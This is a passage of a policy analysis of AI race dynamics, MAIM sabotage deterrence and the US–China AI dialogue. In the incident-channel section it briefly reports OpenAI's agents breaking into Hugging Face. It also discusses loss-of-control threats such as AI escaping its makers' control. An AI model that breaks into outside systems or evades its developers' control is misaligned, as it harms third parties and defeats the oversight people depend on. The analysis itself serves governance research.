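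| Leader's policy while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | Chance if both countries complete the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with all compute for customers | 71% | 96% |
| Only older models allowed in AI research | 87% | 97% |
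| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |

The monthly limit lowers the risk from the leader alone from 75% to 65%, and the rule on older models lowers it to 68%. Both slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when models are most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up and runs equally dangerous models with less safety knowledge. Under the monthly limit, the follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. The fixed shares of compute do better because they spread the delay over the whole takeoff.

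This reverses the ranking of the AI Futures Project, which considers a limit on risk the best form of regulation if done well. The group wants to slow down late because more capable AIs could then help with safety research. Gan's calibration leaves this benefit out because it gives a month of safety research the same value at every level of capability. The group would also let American companies speed up again if China came close to dominance. Gan's result is therefore a good reason to test domestic rules against a racing rival, but it does little to justify rejecting late slowdowns altogether.

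In both analyses, one country gains little time by slowing down alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain at most a year or so this way. Dean and Larsen expect that limiting capabilities research to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would cause about a year's delay, which they think would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover.

In this model, restrictions aimed at the follower are safer for the leader. Halving diffusion, for example through better security at the leader's laboratories, lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which is roughly what chip controls might do, lengthens it to 13.5 months.

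### Whether a joint pause ends the danger

When both countries keep a pause and continue safety research, the simulated chance of catastrophe falls to 27% after a 12-month pause, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. These figures apply if the first country to complete the takeoff ends the danger everywhere, perhaps by intervening against other projects. If the second country's takeoff continues instead, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79%. In Dewey's terms, the pause lowers the hazard, but ending the risk period depends on a single actor able to stop everyone else.

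The low figures also depend on how much people can learn during a pause. According to the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), devoting all compute to safety research would halve the hazard every 2.9 months, but nobody has measured how productive such research is. What people learn also has to work on later models.

Growing compute also makes the eventual takeoff faster. After a 36-month pause, a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months takes 3.6 months. In the model, this extra speed is not more dangerous in itself, because the danger of training stronger models depends on how far capability rises, not how quickly. If institutions need time to notice and correct mistakes, the figures for long pauses are too optimistic.

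### Testing the assumptions

A race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe in the main example, but an 80% chance in the simulation. At 80%, restarting the race has an expected payoff of −0.2, so the leader would rather let the follower cheat. No amount of monitoring can deter a follower that knows this. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat of racing believable, and the agreement works until month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff has only a 25% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable immediately, but cooperation prevents less harm and is worthwhile only until month 0.1. An agreement that relies on this threat therefore needs a danger large enough to justify monitoring, but not so large that nobody would carry out the threat.

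A country's payoffs would also change with its leaders. A new president who thinks the risk from a race is 20% instead of 40% would value a race at 1.6 and gain only 0.9 from cooperating. Deterring the United States would require monitoring that costs 1.3, even with a 12-month window, so the president would refuse to renew the agreement.

Gan calculates how the follower's catch-up time shrinks but assumes a fixed 12-month window for answering a secret advance by the leader. If that window shrinks too, the agreement may last only until month 12.4. The result also depends on counting being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. But if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still complete the takeoff first. Being overtaken would therefore be a defeat only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for example because the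 follower could use it for sabotage.

In the model, monitoring uses only money and other resources. At the start, it uses up 0.86 of the 1.5 that each country gains. If inspections also exposed military secrets, a government that valued those secrets at more than the remaining 0.64 would refuse to sign.

The standard for deterrence is also low, which is worrying if a single successful breakout could cause a catastrophe. With a 32% chance of detection in time, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which would cost the countries more than three times what the agreement is worth to them. The model also leaves out false alarms by inspectors.

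Each country in the model is a single decision-maker with full control over its companies. Nationalisation would bring real governments closer to this. If it also made projects more secret, diffusion might slow, lengthening the response window. But if secrecy doubled the cost of monitoring, the agreement would fail from the start. There may also be more than two players. Davidson points out in an essay for Forethought that as chips accumulate, more companies and countries become able to set off a very fast intelligence explosion.

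### Capping compute during a five-year pause

The response window shrinks because the follower's research capacity keeps growing. If compute stayed fixed during the pause, Gan's equations give a constant catch-up time of about 15 months, and the agreement would remain worthwhile indefinitely. Slower growth would also help a great deal. The first figure in the table is Gan's, and the others apply the same equations and payoffs to slower growth.

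| Growth of compute during the pause | Last workable month |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 18.9 |
| Doubles every 12 months | about 42 |
| Doubles every 18 months | about 65 |
| None | no limit |

The six-month rate is realistic for a leading company today. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, or doubling every six months. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which means it doubled every seven to eight months. A pause could slow this growth, since companies might buy fewer chips if they could not train stronger models.

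If compute doubled every six months for five years, it would grow about a thousandfold. By the end, the follower could catch up in about 1.1 months, and monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes for the agreement to be worthwhile. A government that needed five weeks to restart its programme would have no time to respond.

Under Plan A, compute would grow more slowly during the pause, by 1.3- to 2-fold a year. If it doubled every year, the agreement would stop being worthwhile after about three and a half years. With growth in the middle of the range, it could just about last five. These estimates assume that one country stays six months behind the other and that both pause at the beginning of the takeoff. Plan A would instead narrow the gap between the countries and pause near the end, when research is ten times as productive for the same compute. Both differences would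 shorten the time the agreement could last.

A cap on compute would therefore make a long pause more stable, but it would leave companies with fewer chips for customers and a country that resumed development with less compute for safety. In Gan's companion paper, a laboratory that starts a year late has four times as much compute, so it can match its original pace of research with an eighth of its total instead of half and use the difference for safety. With a cap, it would lose that extra compute for safety.

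A cap would also have to cover hidden chips, and it would not stop algorithms from improving. If the compute a secret project needed for the same research halved every six months, the response window would shrink as it does in Gan's example, even if the project added no chips.

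## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In Gan's model, a country that discovers its rival's secret advance restarts its own AI programme, but it could instead disable the rival's. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy around this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect a great power that sees a rival nearing dominance in AI to sabotage its project before it is finished. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from seeking dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

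Sabotage could mean secretly spoiling a training run, openly launching a cyberattack, physically damaging data centres or, as a last resort, attacking targets unrelated to AI. Plan A's threat to destroy data centres works similarly, but it is part of a negotiated deal, whereas MAIM is supposed to begin without one.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same centre, explain the motive for sabotage in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). A state with sole control of superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrent. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger too, so they have reason to stop the project in either case. Hendrycks and Khoja think an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the work of developing better AI, most deserves such a response.

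Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose measures to keep the arrangement stable:

- Governments describe an escalation ladder, a series of responses from mild to severe, so that a rival can back down early.
- They keep discussing which AI projects they would consider intolerable.
- They build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.
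- They let each other check data centres, so that nobody attacks one that only serves customers.

### What the threat depends on

MAIM works only if a rival notices the bid for dominance in time, its threat to respond is credible, it can do enough damage to matter, and its retaliation stops short of a major war.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the researcher Oscar Delaney gives rough odds for a similar chain, assuming that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they would, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM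 slows AI by six months or more.

China may not share the fear that the first step requires. Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Chinese experts do not appear to foresee a sudden moment of defeat. In November 2026, jacquesthibs described Chinese AI companies in *Trump on superintelligence* as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

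A weaker state might also stay safe without attacking anyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. But the paper warns that even an unjustified fear of losing those forces could make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

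### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM lacks most of them.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A launch, which is unmistakable | Gradual progress with no obvious threshold |
| Warning | Defenders can see missiles coming | Projects may be hidden, and outsiders struggle to judge what an AI can do |
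| Attribution | Defenders know who attacked | Attackers can disguise themselves more easily |
| Ability to strike back | Very likely to survive a first strike | Unknown against advanced AI |
| Effect of the response | Almost certain devastation | Uncertain, because developers can rebuild or move |
| Control | Warheads are very unlikely to launch themselves | An AI may escape its makers' control |
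| Shared understanding | Both sides know what would follow | Few governments think in these terms yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM should not be judged by the standard of nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack after it happens, as in nuclear deterrence. The threat therefore does not depend on weapons that survive a first strike, or on the victim knowing who carried out the sabotage. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

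A model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain why the difference matters. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs I to attempt and has a probability π of disarming the enemy. If it fails, retaliation does damage D. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must exceed about 122 when the strike is 90% likely to succeed, and 9,100 when it is 10% likely to succeed. A secure ability to retaliate therefore makes waiting safe for both sides.

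In the paper's model of an AGI race, a winner that controlled its AGI would dominate the loser, leaving it unable to retaliate. If the winner failed to control its AGI, the loser would suffer the catastrophe too. A state that is losing the race therefore has to act before its rival finishes, if it is to act at all.

Mazarr says MAIM therefore "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War. Peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, while MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer some of the points in the table in their reply, but they accept this difference. One defender of the proposal, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, agrees that MAIM is less stable than MAD, but thinks its problems are manageable while security is poor and there are few frontier data centres.

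### Unclear red lines and hidden projects

A red line is a limit that triggers a response when crossed. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion makes a poor red line because a state can approach it through many small advances, none of which seems worth a war. AI took over a growing share of Anthropic's research during 2026, with no obvious moment for a rival to attack. By the time AI does all the research, superintelligence might be only days or weeks away.

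Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, the step from recursion to superintelligence takes months or years. They also think a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. If talks fail to settle what a state will not tolerate, the state can convey it through mild sabotage early on.

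Vagueness probably works better for deterring an attack on a power grid, which governments everywhere recognise as hostile, than for deterring research that companies do every day. The reply about timing also offers little protection if the takeoff lasts only weeks.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could monitor rivals' AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. He argues that chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because better algorithms, model designs or uses of data can matter just as much. American officials of both parties said that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025. The United States may also find it harder to spy on Chinese companies than China does to spy on American ones, and either side could spread false information to make its AI look weaker.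 Spying creates its own problem, because an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it.

Mistakes are likely even if intelligence is good. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rival makes a bid for dominance. Suppose also that intelligence agencies detect 90% of bids, but raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Only 27% of alarms would then be genuine. A government that attacked after every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects, but if it waited for more evidence, it might be too late to stop a real bid.

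*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would reduce these errors. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat is supposed to secure inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry it out. A state could threaten other targets instead, but that would be closer to blackmail. Abecassis recommends moving the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can see more easily.

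### Whether sabotage would do enough

The United States and China would each have to disrupt hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory, and Mazarr says neither could do this without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are more vulnerable than that. Frontier AI depends on a few enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, on companies with lax security and on a fragile supply of chips. Defending all of these would take a lot of time and effort and make it harder for the defender to compete.

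Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. If somebody damages a model, developers can restore an earlier copy, and even the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotage each other and continue more slowly. Even military strikes had not halted AI development in any game Abecassis had seen, though the sample was small.

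The Iranian comparison has also become less favourable to MAIM. By November 2026, American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities had "not thus far succeeded", according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Iran is far weaker than China or the United States and has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

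If sabotage only delays a project, it may not deter anyone. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a state that halts its AI programme loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged the programme, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined state, because that state has to spend money on protection instead of research, may choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack, and reveals its intentions if it refuses to negotiate. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way of slowing a race, but it gives up the claim that no state would race.

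### Attribution and escalation

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM works even if nobody can tell who sabotaged a project. Anonymous sabotage would still do damage, but their escalation ladder depends on the victim knowing who is responding to what. The victim could mistake the sabotage for an accident, or blame the wrong country and retaliate against it. In September 2026, American and Chinese experts warned that if an AI system launched a military cyber operation, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)).

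Open attacks avoid this confusion but make retaliation more likely. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case its threat of sabotage would not be credible.

Better security could make escalation worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Yet companies have good reasons to improve security. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run partly to protect model weights from theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign state steals or sabotages its AI. Both measures make sense for a country that wants to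 keep its AI safe from rivals, but MAIM requires that AI to stay vulnerable to them.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Without it, they say, a frightened state might still attack, with no agreed escalation ladder and no warning. They are probably right that rejecting MAIM would not remove the temptation to attack. But publicly preparing to attack could also strengthen a rival's fear that an attack is coming, and Arnold describes how each side might then strike early to avoid being struck first.

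### A substitute for a treaty, or a reason to sign one

Nationalisation does not undo MAIM, because the strategy already assumes that governments are involved. It could even help, since threatening the United States is useful only if the government can make American companies stop. But a secret national project would look more like a bid for dominance than a company's project would, especially if it aimed from the start to delay Chinese AI. It would also be better guarded, and attacking it would be closer to an open act of war.

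MAIM has no end point of its own. It does nothing to solve the control problem, and governments would have to keep watching for as long as anyone could attempt a breakout. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, the chance of at least one false alarm over thirty years with no real bid is about 79%. Cheaper training would also increase the number of projects to watch. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a system with better verification. Delaney likewise thinks whether MAIM lasts depends mainly on verification, because states that cannot check on each other are under pressure to defect first.

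In its simplest form, MAIM could replace a treaty, since it needs no signatures and each state relies on its own spies and weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to treat it as "scaffolding" for agreements. They argue that wary rivals will not accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and will not hurry to build verification tools without a strong reason. The threat of sabotage gives them that reason and a way to enforce the halt.

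The lower-risk game from the race models gives some support to this second view. Suppose that successful sabotage leaves a developer with nothing. A developer that expects its rival to be careful gets 47.5 from caution and 67.5 from rushing, so a 30% chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter it from rushing. If it expects its rival to rush, it gets only 7.5 from caution and 25 from rushing, so deterring it takes a 70% chance. The threat is therefore much more effective when each side has good reason to believe that the other will hold back, and an agreement with inspections can provide that reason.

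Fear alone may not make a state negotiate. The campaign against Iran was also meant to make it negotiate away its nuclear programme, and this had not worked either. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is already the rational choice for both the United States and China. If so, the two governments could reach an agreement without first threatening each other's data centres.

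Mazarr proposes that they formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States make American AI harder to destroy by hiding, dispersing and protecting it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over threats. Resilience would reduce the temptation to strike first. But inspectors would struggle to count hidden and dispersed chips, so this kind of resilience could make a later limit on AI harder to verify.

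Combining a treaty with a threat of sabotage is more convincing than MAIM alone. A treaty with fixed limits on chips and training gives states a clearer red line than "recursion", and inspections reduce false alarms. The threat of sabotage gives the treaty a penalty, which is roughly how MIRI's draft uses force. Sabotage would still be much more dangerous against a nuclear power than against a small state.

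An agreement would also need rules to keep the threat of sabotage effective. A government that signed mainly from fear of it could leave once its data centres were safe from attack. The superpowers faced a similar problem with missile defences, which could have encouraged a first strike by protecting the attacker from retaliation. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences and left both countries vulnerable. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew to build the defences it prohibited.

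## The US–China dialogue on AI since September 2026

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of accidents, but they have signed no AI agreement resembling the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Presidents Trump and Xi decided to hold the government talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the two leading AI powers needed to work together to promote the technology and govern it better.

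Officials had last held such talks in May 2024, under President Biden. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds the gap of more than two years remarkable, given the pace of AI and the growing number of incidents. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the 2024 talks as one of several ways to steady the whole relationship, as it had treated talks on climate. The American side, run by the White House and the State Department, was more interested in managing specific risks. China could therefore consider a meeting successful even if the Americans learned nothing from it.

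### Two texts of one agreement

At talks with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The talks left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Three days later, Xi began a state visit to Washington, after which each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The American wording here is as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese wording is from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

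| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
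| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless while the two governments are only exchanging views, but it would cause trouble in a treaty that restricted superintelligence in the usual sense, because the American term also covers ordinary chatbots.

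The agreement on AI is the seventh of eight items in the Chinese text.

### What the incident channel could do

Neither text defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington had originally proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Even that threshold could be interpreted differently by each side. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they harmed no Chinese computers, so an American official could have treated the attack as a company's problem, but a Chinese official might have wanted to know at once that a leading American developer had lost control of its agents.

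The channel's most obvious use is to keep governments from mistaking an accident for an attack. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, warn that an AI-enabled cyber incident could easily be misread as deliberate escalation. Suppose American officials find a Chinese AI agent inside a power company's network and think an accident and an attack equally likely. They would learn almost nothing from a Chinese denial, since China would deny an attack too. A warning that arrived before they found the agent would be much better evidence of an accident. If China gave early warning of 60% of its accidents and sent a false warning in only 5% of deliberate attacks, a warning would raise the probability of an accident from 50% to 92%.

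Speed is therefore essential, and the officials on duty would need permission to send a warning without consulting their leaders first. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

A government has the least reason to use the channel when one of its laboratories loses control of a self-improving model, which is the accident that matters most here. A warning would reveal to its rival that the model existed and roughly how capable it was, and a rival that had threatened to sabotage such projects might then attack. Nationalisation would make it easier to stay silent. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but if a defence ministry owned the laboratory, the ministry would decide whether to tell other countries.

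### November and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue should protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings between them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) adds that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight. Assessment is the most promising of these topics, because two governments that agree on which test results are alarming could later base a limit on them.

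The November exchange had not yet taken place on the 17th. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Neither the Chinese account of that meeting nor Bessent's remarks after it mention a session of the dialogue, and neither government appears to have announced a result by early December.

Only the American side made a statement about military AI after the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said on television the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes at length, he applied the rule at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to a "major military operation". The broader version would forbid a drone from choosing its own target, but the narrower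 one probably would not. The narrower version fits American policy better, since the Defense Department had punished Anthropic earlier in the year for refusing to supply Claude for lethal autonomous warfare.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no such agreement. It reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks, so that AI always remains under human control. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the commitment in their accounts. Neither side has explained how the new understanding would work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Even the broad version would only cover how armed forces use finished models, so a company could train a superintelligence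 without breaking it.

The public commitments since September leave out most of what the more ambitious proposals depend on:

- limits on training runs, on chips or on what a model is able to do
- inspections, or even an exchange of figures on chips and data centres
- consequences for a country that hides an incident or breaks the understanding on military AI
- a duty to stop a project after a serious accident.

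So far, the dialogue might make an accidental war less likely, but it does nothing to reduce the number of risky projects or the risk from each one.

### Reasons for restraint and reasons to race

The clearest Chinese case for restraint is the November essay in the journal Qiushi. It warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival and that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay gives officials and scholars political cover to discuss the subject, but it does not set policy, and Chinese companies may take superintelligence less seriously than the journal does. Tsinghua CISS gives a more familiar reason for restraint. AI could help small groups or even individuals misuse biology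 in ways once possible only for state laboratories, and neither country would gain from that, whichever is ahead.

Chinese officials also want AI to grow. In September, Beijing presented the dialogue as a way to advance the technology (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build up its own chip industry.

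American officials have a reason to talk besides the risks Bessent listed. Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) say the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This makes the dialogue easier to defend in Congress, but it also gives Chinese negotiators a good reason to reveal as little as possible.

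The American case for racing is more prominent. According to Berkowitz, Trump has said that beating China is what matters most in AI. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supports the dialogue but says it must not "drift toward global governance". His condition seems to rule out a joint inspectorate, and perhaps any body with the power to set limits.

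The worry that slowing down would let China catch up is well founded if the United States slows down alone. MIRI estimated that a Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. The worry is weaker for a joint slowdown, but it still applies, because Chinese chipmakers could keep improving while models stood still, and the United States would lose part of its advantage in compute even if China never cheated. Negotiators could address this by limiting both chips and training, but the September talks left out the American controls on chips.

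On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Washington has also considered limiting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to their most capable ones, according to Quartz (2026). Keeping chips out of the dialogue probably made it easier to start, but relief from chip controls is one of the few things the United States could offer China in return for a limit.

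### Trade pressure, automatic brakes and a compact

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept permanent second place in AI. That claim counts against any plan that slows China while preserving an American lead, such as Dario Amodei's. They also want the United States to be ready to use trade pressure to get a deal that binds both countries. This addresses a weakness of the present dialogue, in which a government loses nothing by refusing to go further.

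Losing trade could be the penalty for rushing that the lower-risk game called for, but only if a country gets the trade back when it is careful. If Washington kept its trade restrictions whatever China did, China would still do better by rushing. The United States also needs to be deterred, and China has the means. China answered American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

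Trade pressure works slowly, however. Large economies can endure an embargo for months or years, while a fast takeoff might take weeks. Throttling trade could persuade a reluctant government to negotiate, but it would do little to stop a breakout that had already begun. It could also backfire if Beijing saw it as another attempt to hold China back, so the threat would have to come with a credible offer of near parity.

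Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that do not require the two countries to trust each other. This is appealing because they could agree on what counts as danger before either knows which of them will reach it first. Whether development stops when a sign appears depends heavily on the default. If each government independently has a 60% chance of wanting to stop, the chance of a stop is 36% when both must agree to stop, and 84% when both must agree to continue.

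An automatic brake of this kind would let either government delay the other's AI industry, and Kratsios would surely call that global governance. It would also still require some trust, because both sides have to believe the measurements. A sign such as "AI does most of a developer's research" appears only in internal records, so checking it would require evaluators or hardware that both governments accept. Signs that outsiders can see, such as the size of a data centre, are easier to agree on but are weaker evidence of danger.

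Britain is trying a wider forum, the G20. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from Burnham's office, lists the compact's aims as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and several other countries that could host frontier projects if the two superpowers stopped.

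The compact's section on disclosure could be its most useful part, since it might define what counts as an incident, a definition the bilateral channel lacks. Independent checks will be harder to obtain. The G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors, and Stan notes that the United States has already asked it not to govern AI. A compact that both superpowers signed would therefore probably state principles but set no limits, at least under the current American administration.

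### From a hotline to inspections

Some people compare the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is more encouraging than it first appears, because the American–Soviet hotline eventually led to a system that included inspections. The two governments set up the hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of unexplained incidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to announce certain missile launches in advance. In 1987 they agreed to open permanent risk reduction centres. They signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty three months later, and the new centres carried the notices that its inspections required.

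An AI channel could grow in a similar way, but the right-hand columns are inferences from the precedent. Neither government has adopted them as a plan.

| American–Soviet step | Possible counterpart for AI | What the governments would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | The incident channel | Staff on duty at all hours |
| Duty to report accidents and announce launches, 1971 | Duty to report AI incidents and announce large training runs | A definition of an incident and a threshold in FLOP |
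| Permanent centres and inspections, 1987 | A shared register of chips and visits to data centres | Access for inspectors and an agreed response to a breach |

The middle step would already allow some checking. If American intelligence independently learned of ten serious incidents at Chinese laboratories, and China had reported eight of them, that would suggest a reporting rate of about 80%. The true rate would probably be lower, since a government is more likely to report what it thinks the other side will discover anyway. Still, such a record would give negotiators evidence about each other's honesty that they do not have today.

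The hotline is a poor model for how quickly the governments may need to act on AI. Inspections came 24 years after the first line, and the Soviet arsenal grew roughly tenfold in the meantime, which shows that an arms race can continue while a channel is open. If AI research could be fully automated within a few years, the governments would have to go through the same stages many times faster, and would probably have to negotiate the later ones before they knew whether the earlier ones worked.

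They would also need agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without them, support from the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing mechanism based partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They think such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in them. This is sensible advice for sustaining a dialogue, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope that the dialogue will grow, because a limit on AI development would be broad in scope.

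### A new president or a crisis over Taiwan

Disputes over other issues can halt even narrow talks. China cancelled meetings under the maritime agreement in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the meetings did not resume until April 2024. Xi warned Trump about Taiwan again in Shenzhen, in the same conversation in which he called for cooperation on AI. The two armed forces have also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so even that part of the arrangement was unfinished in September.

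The trade truce around the dialogue is equally fragile. The leaders extended it by only two months in September and are due to discuss its future when they meet in Miami in mid-December. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the détente.

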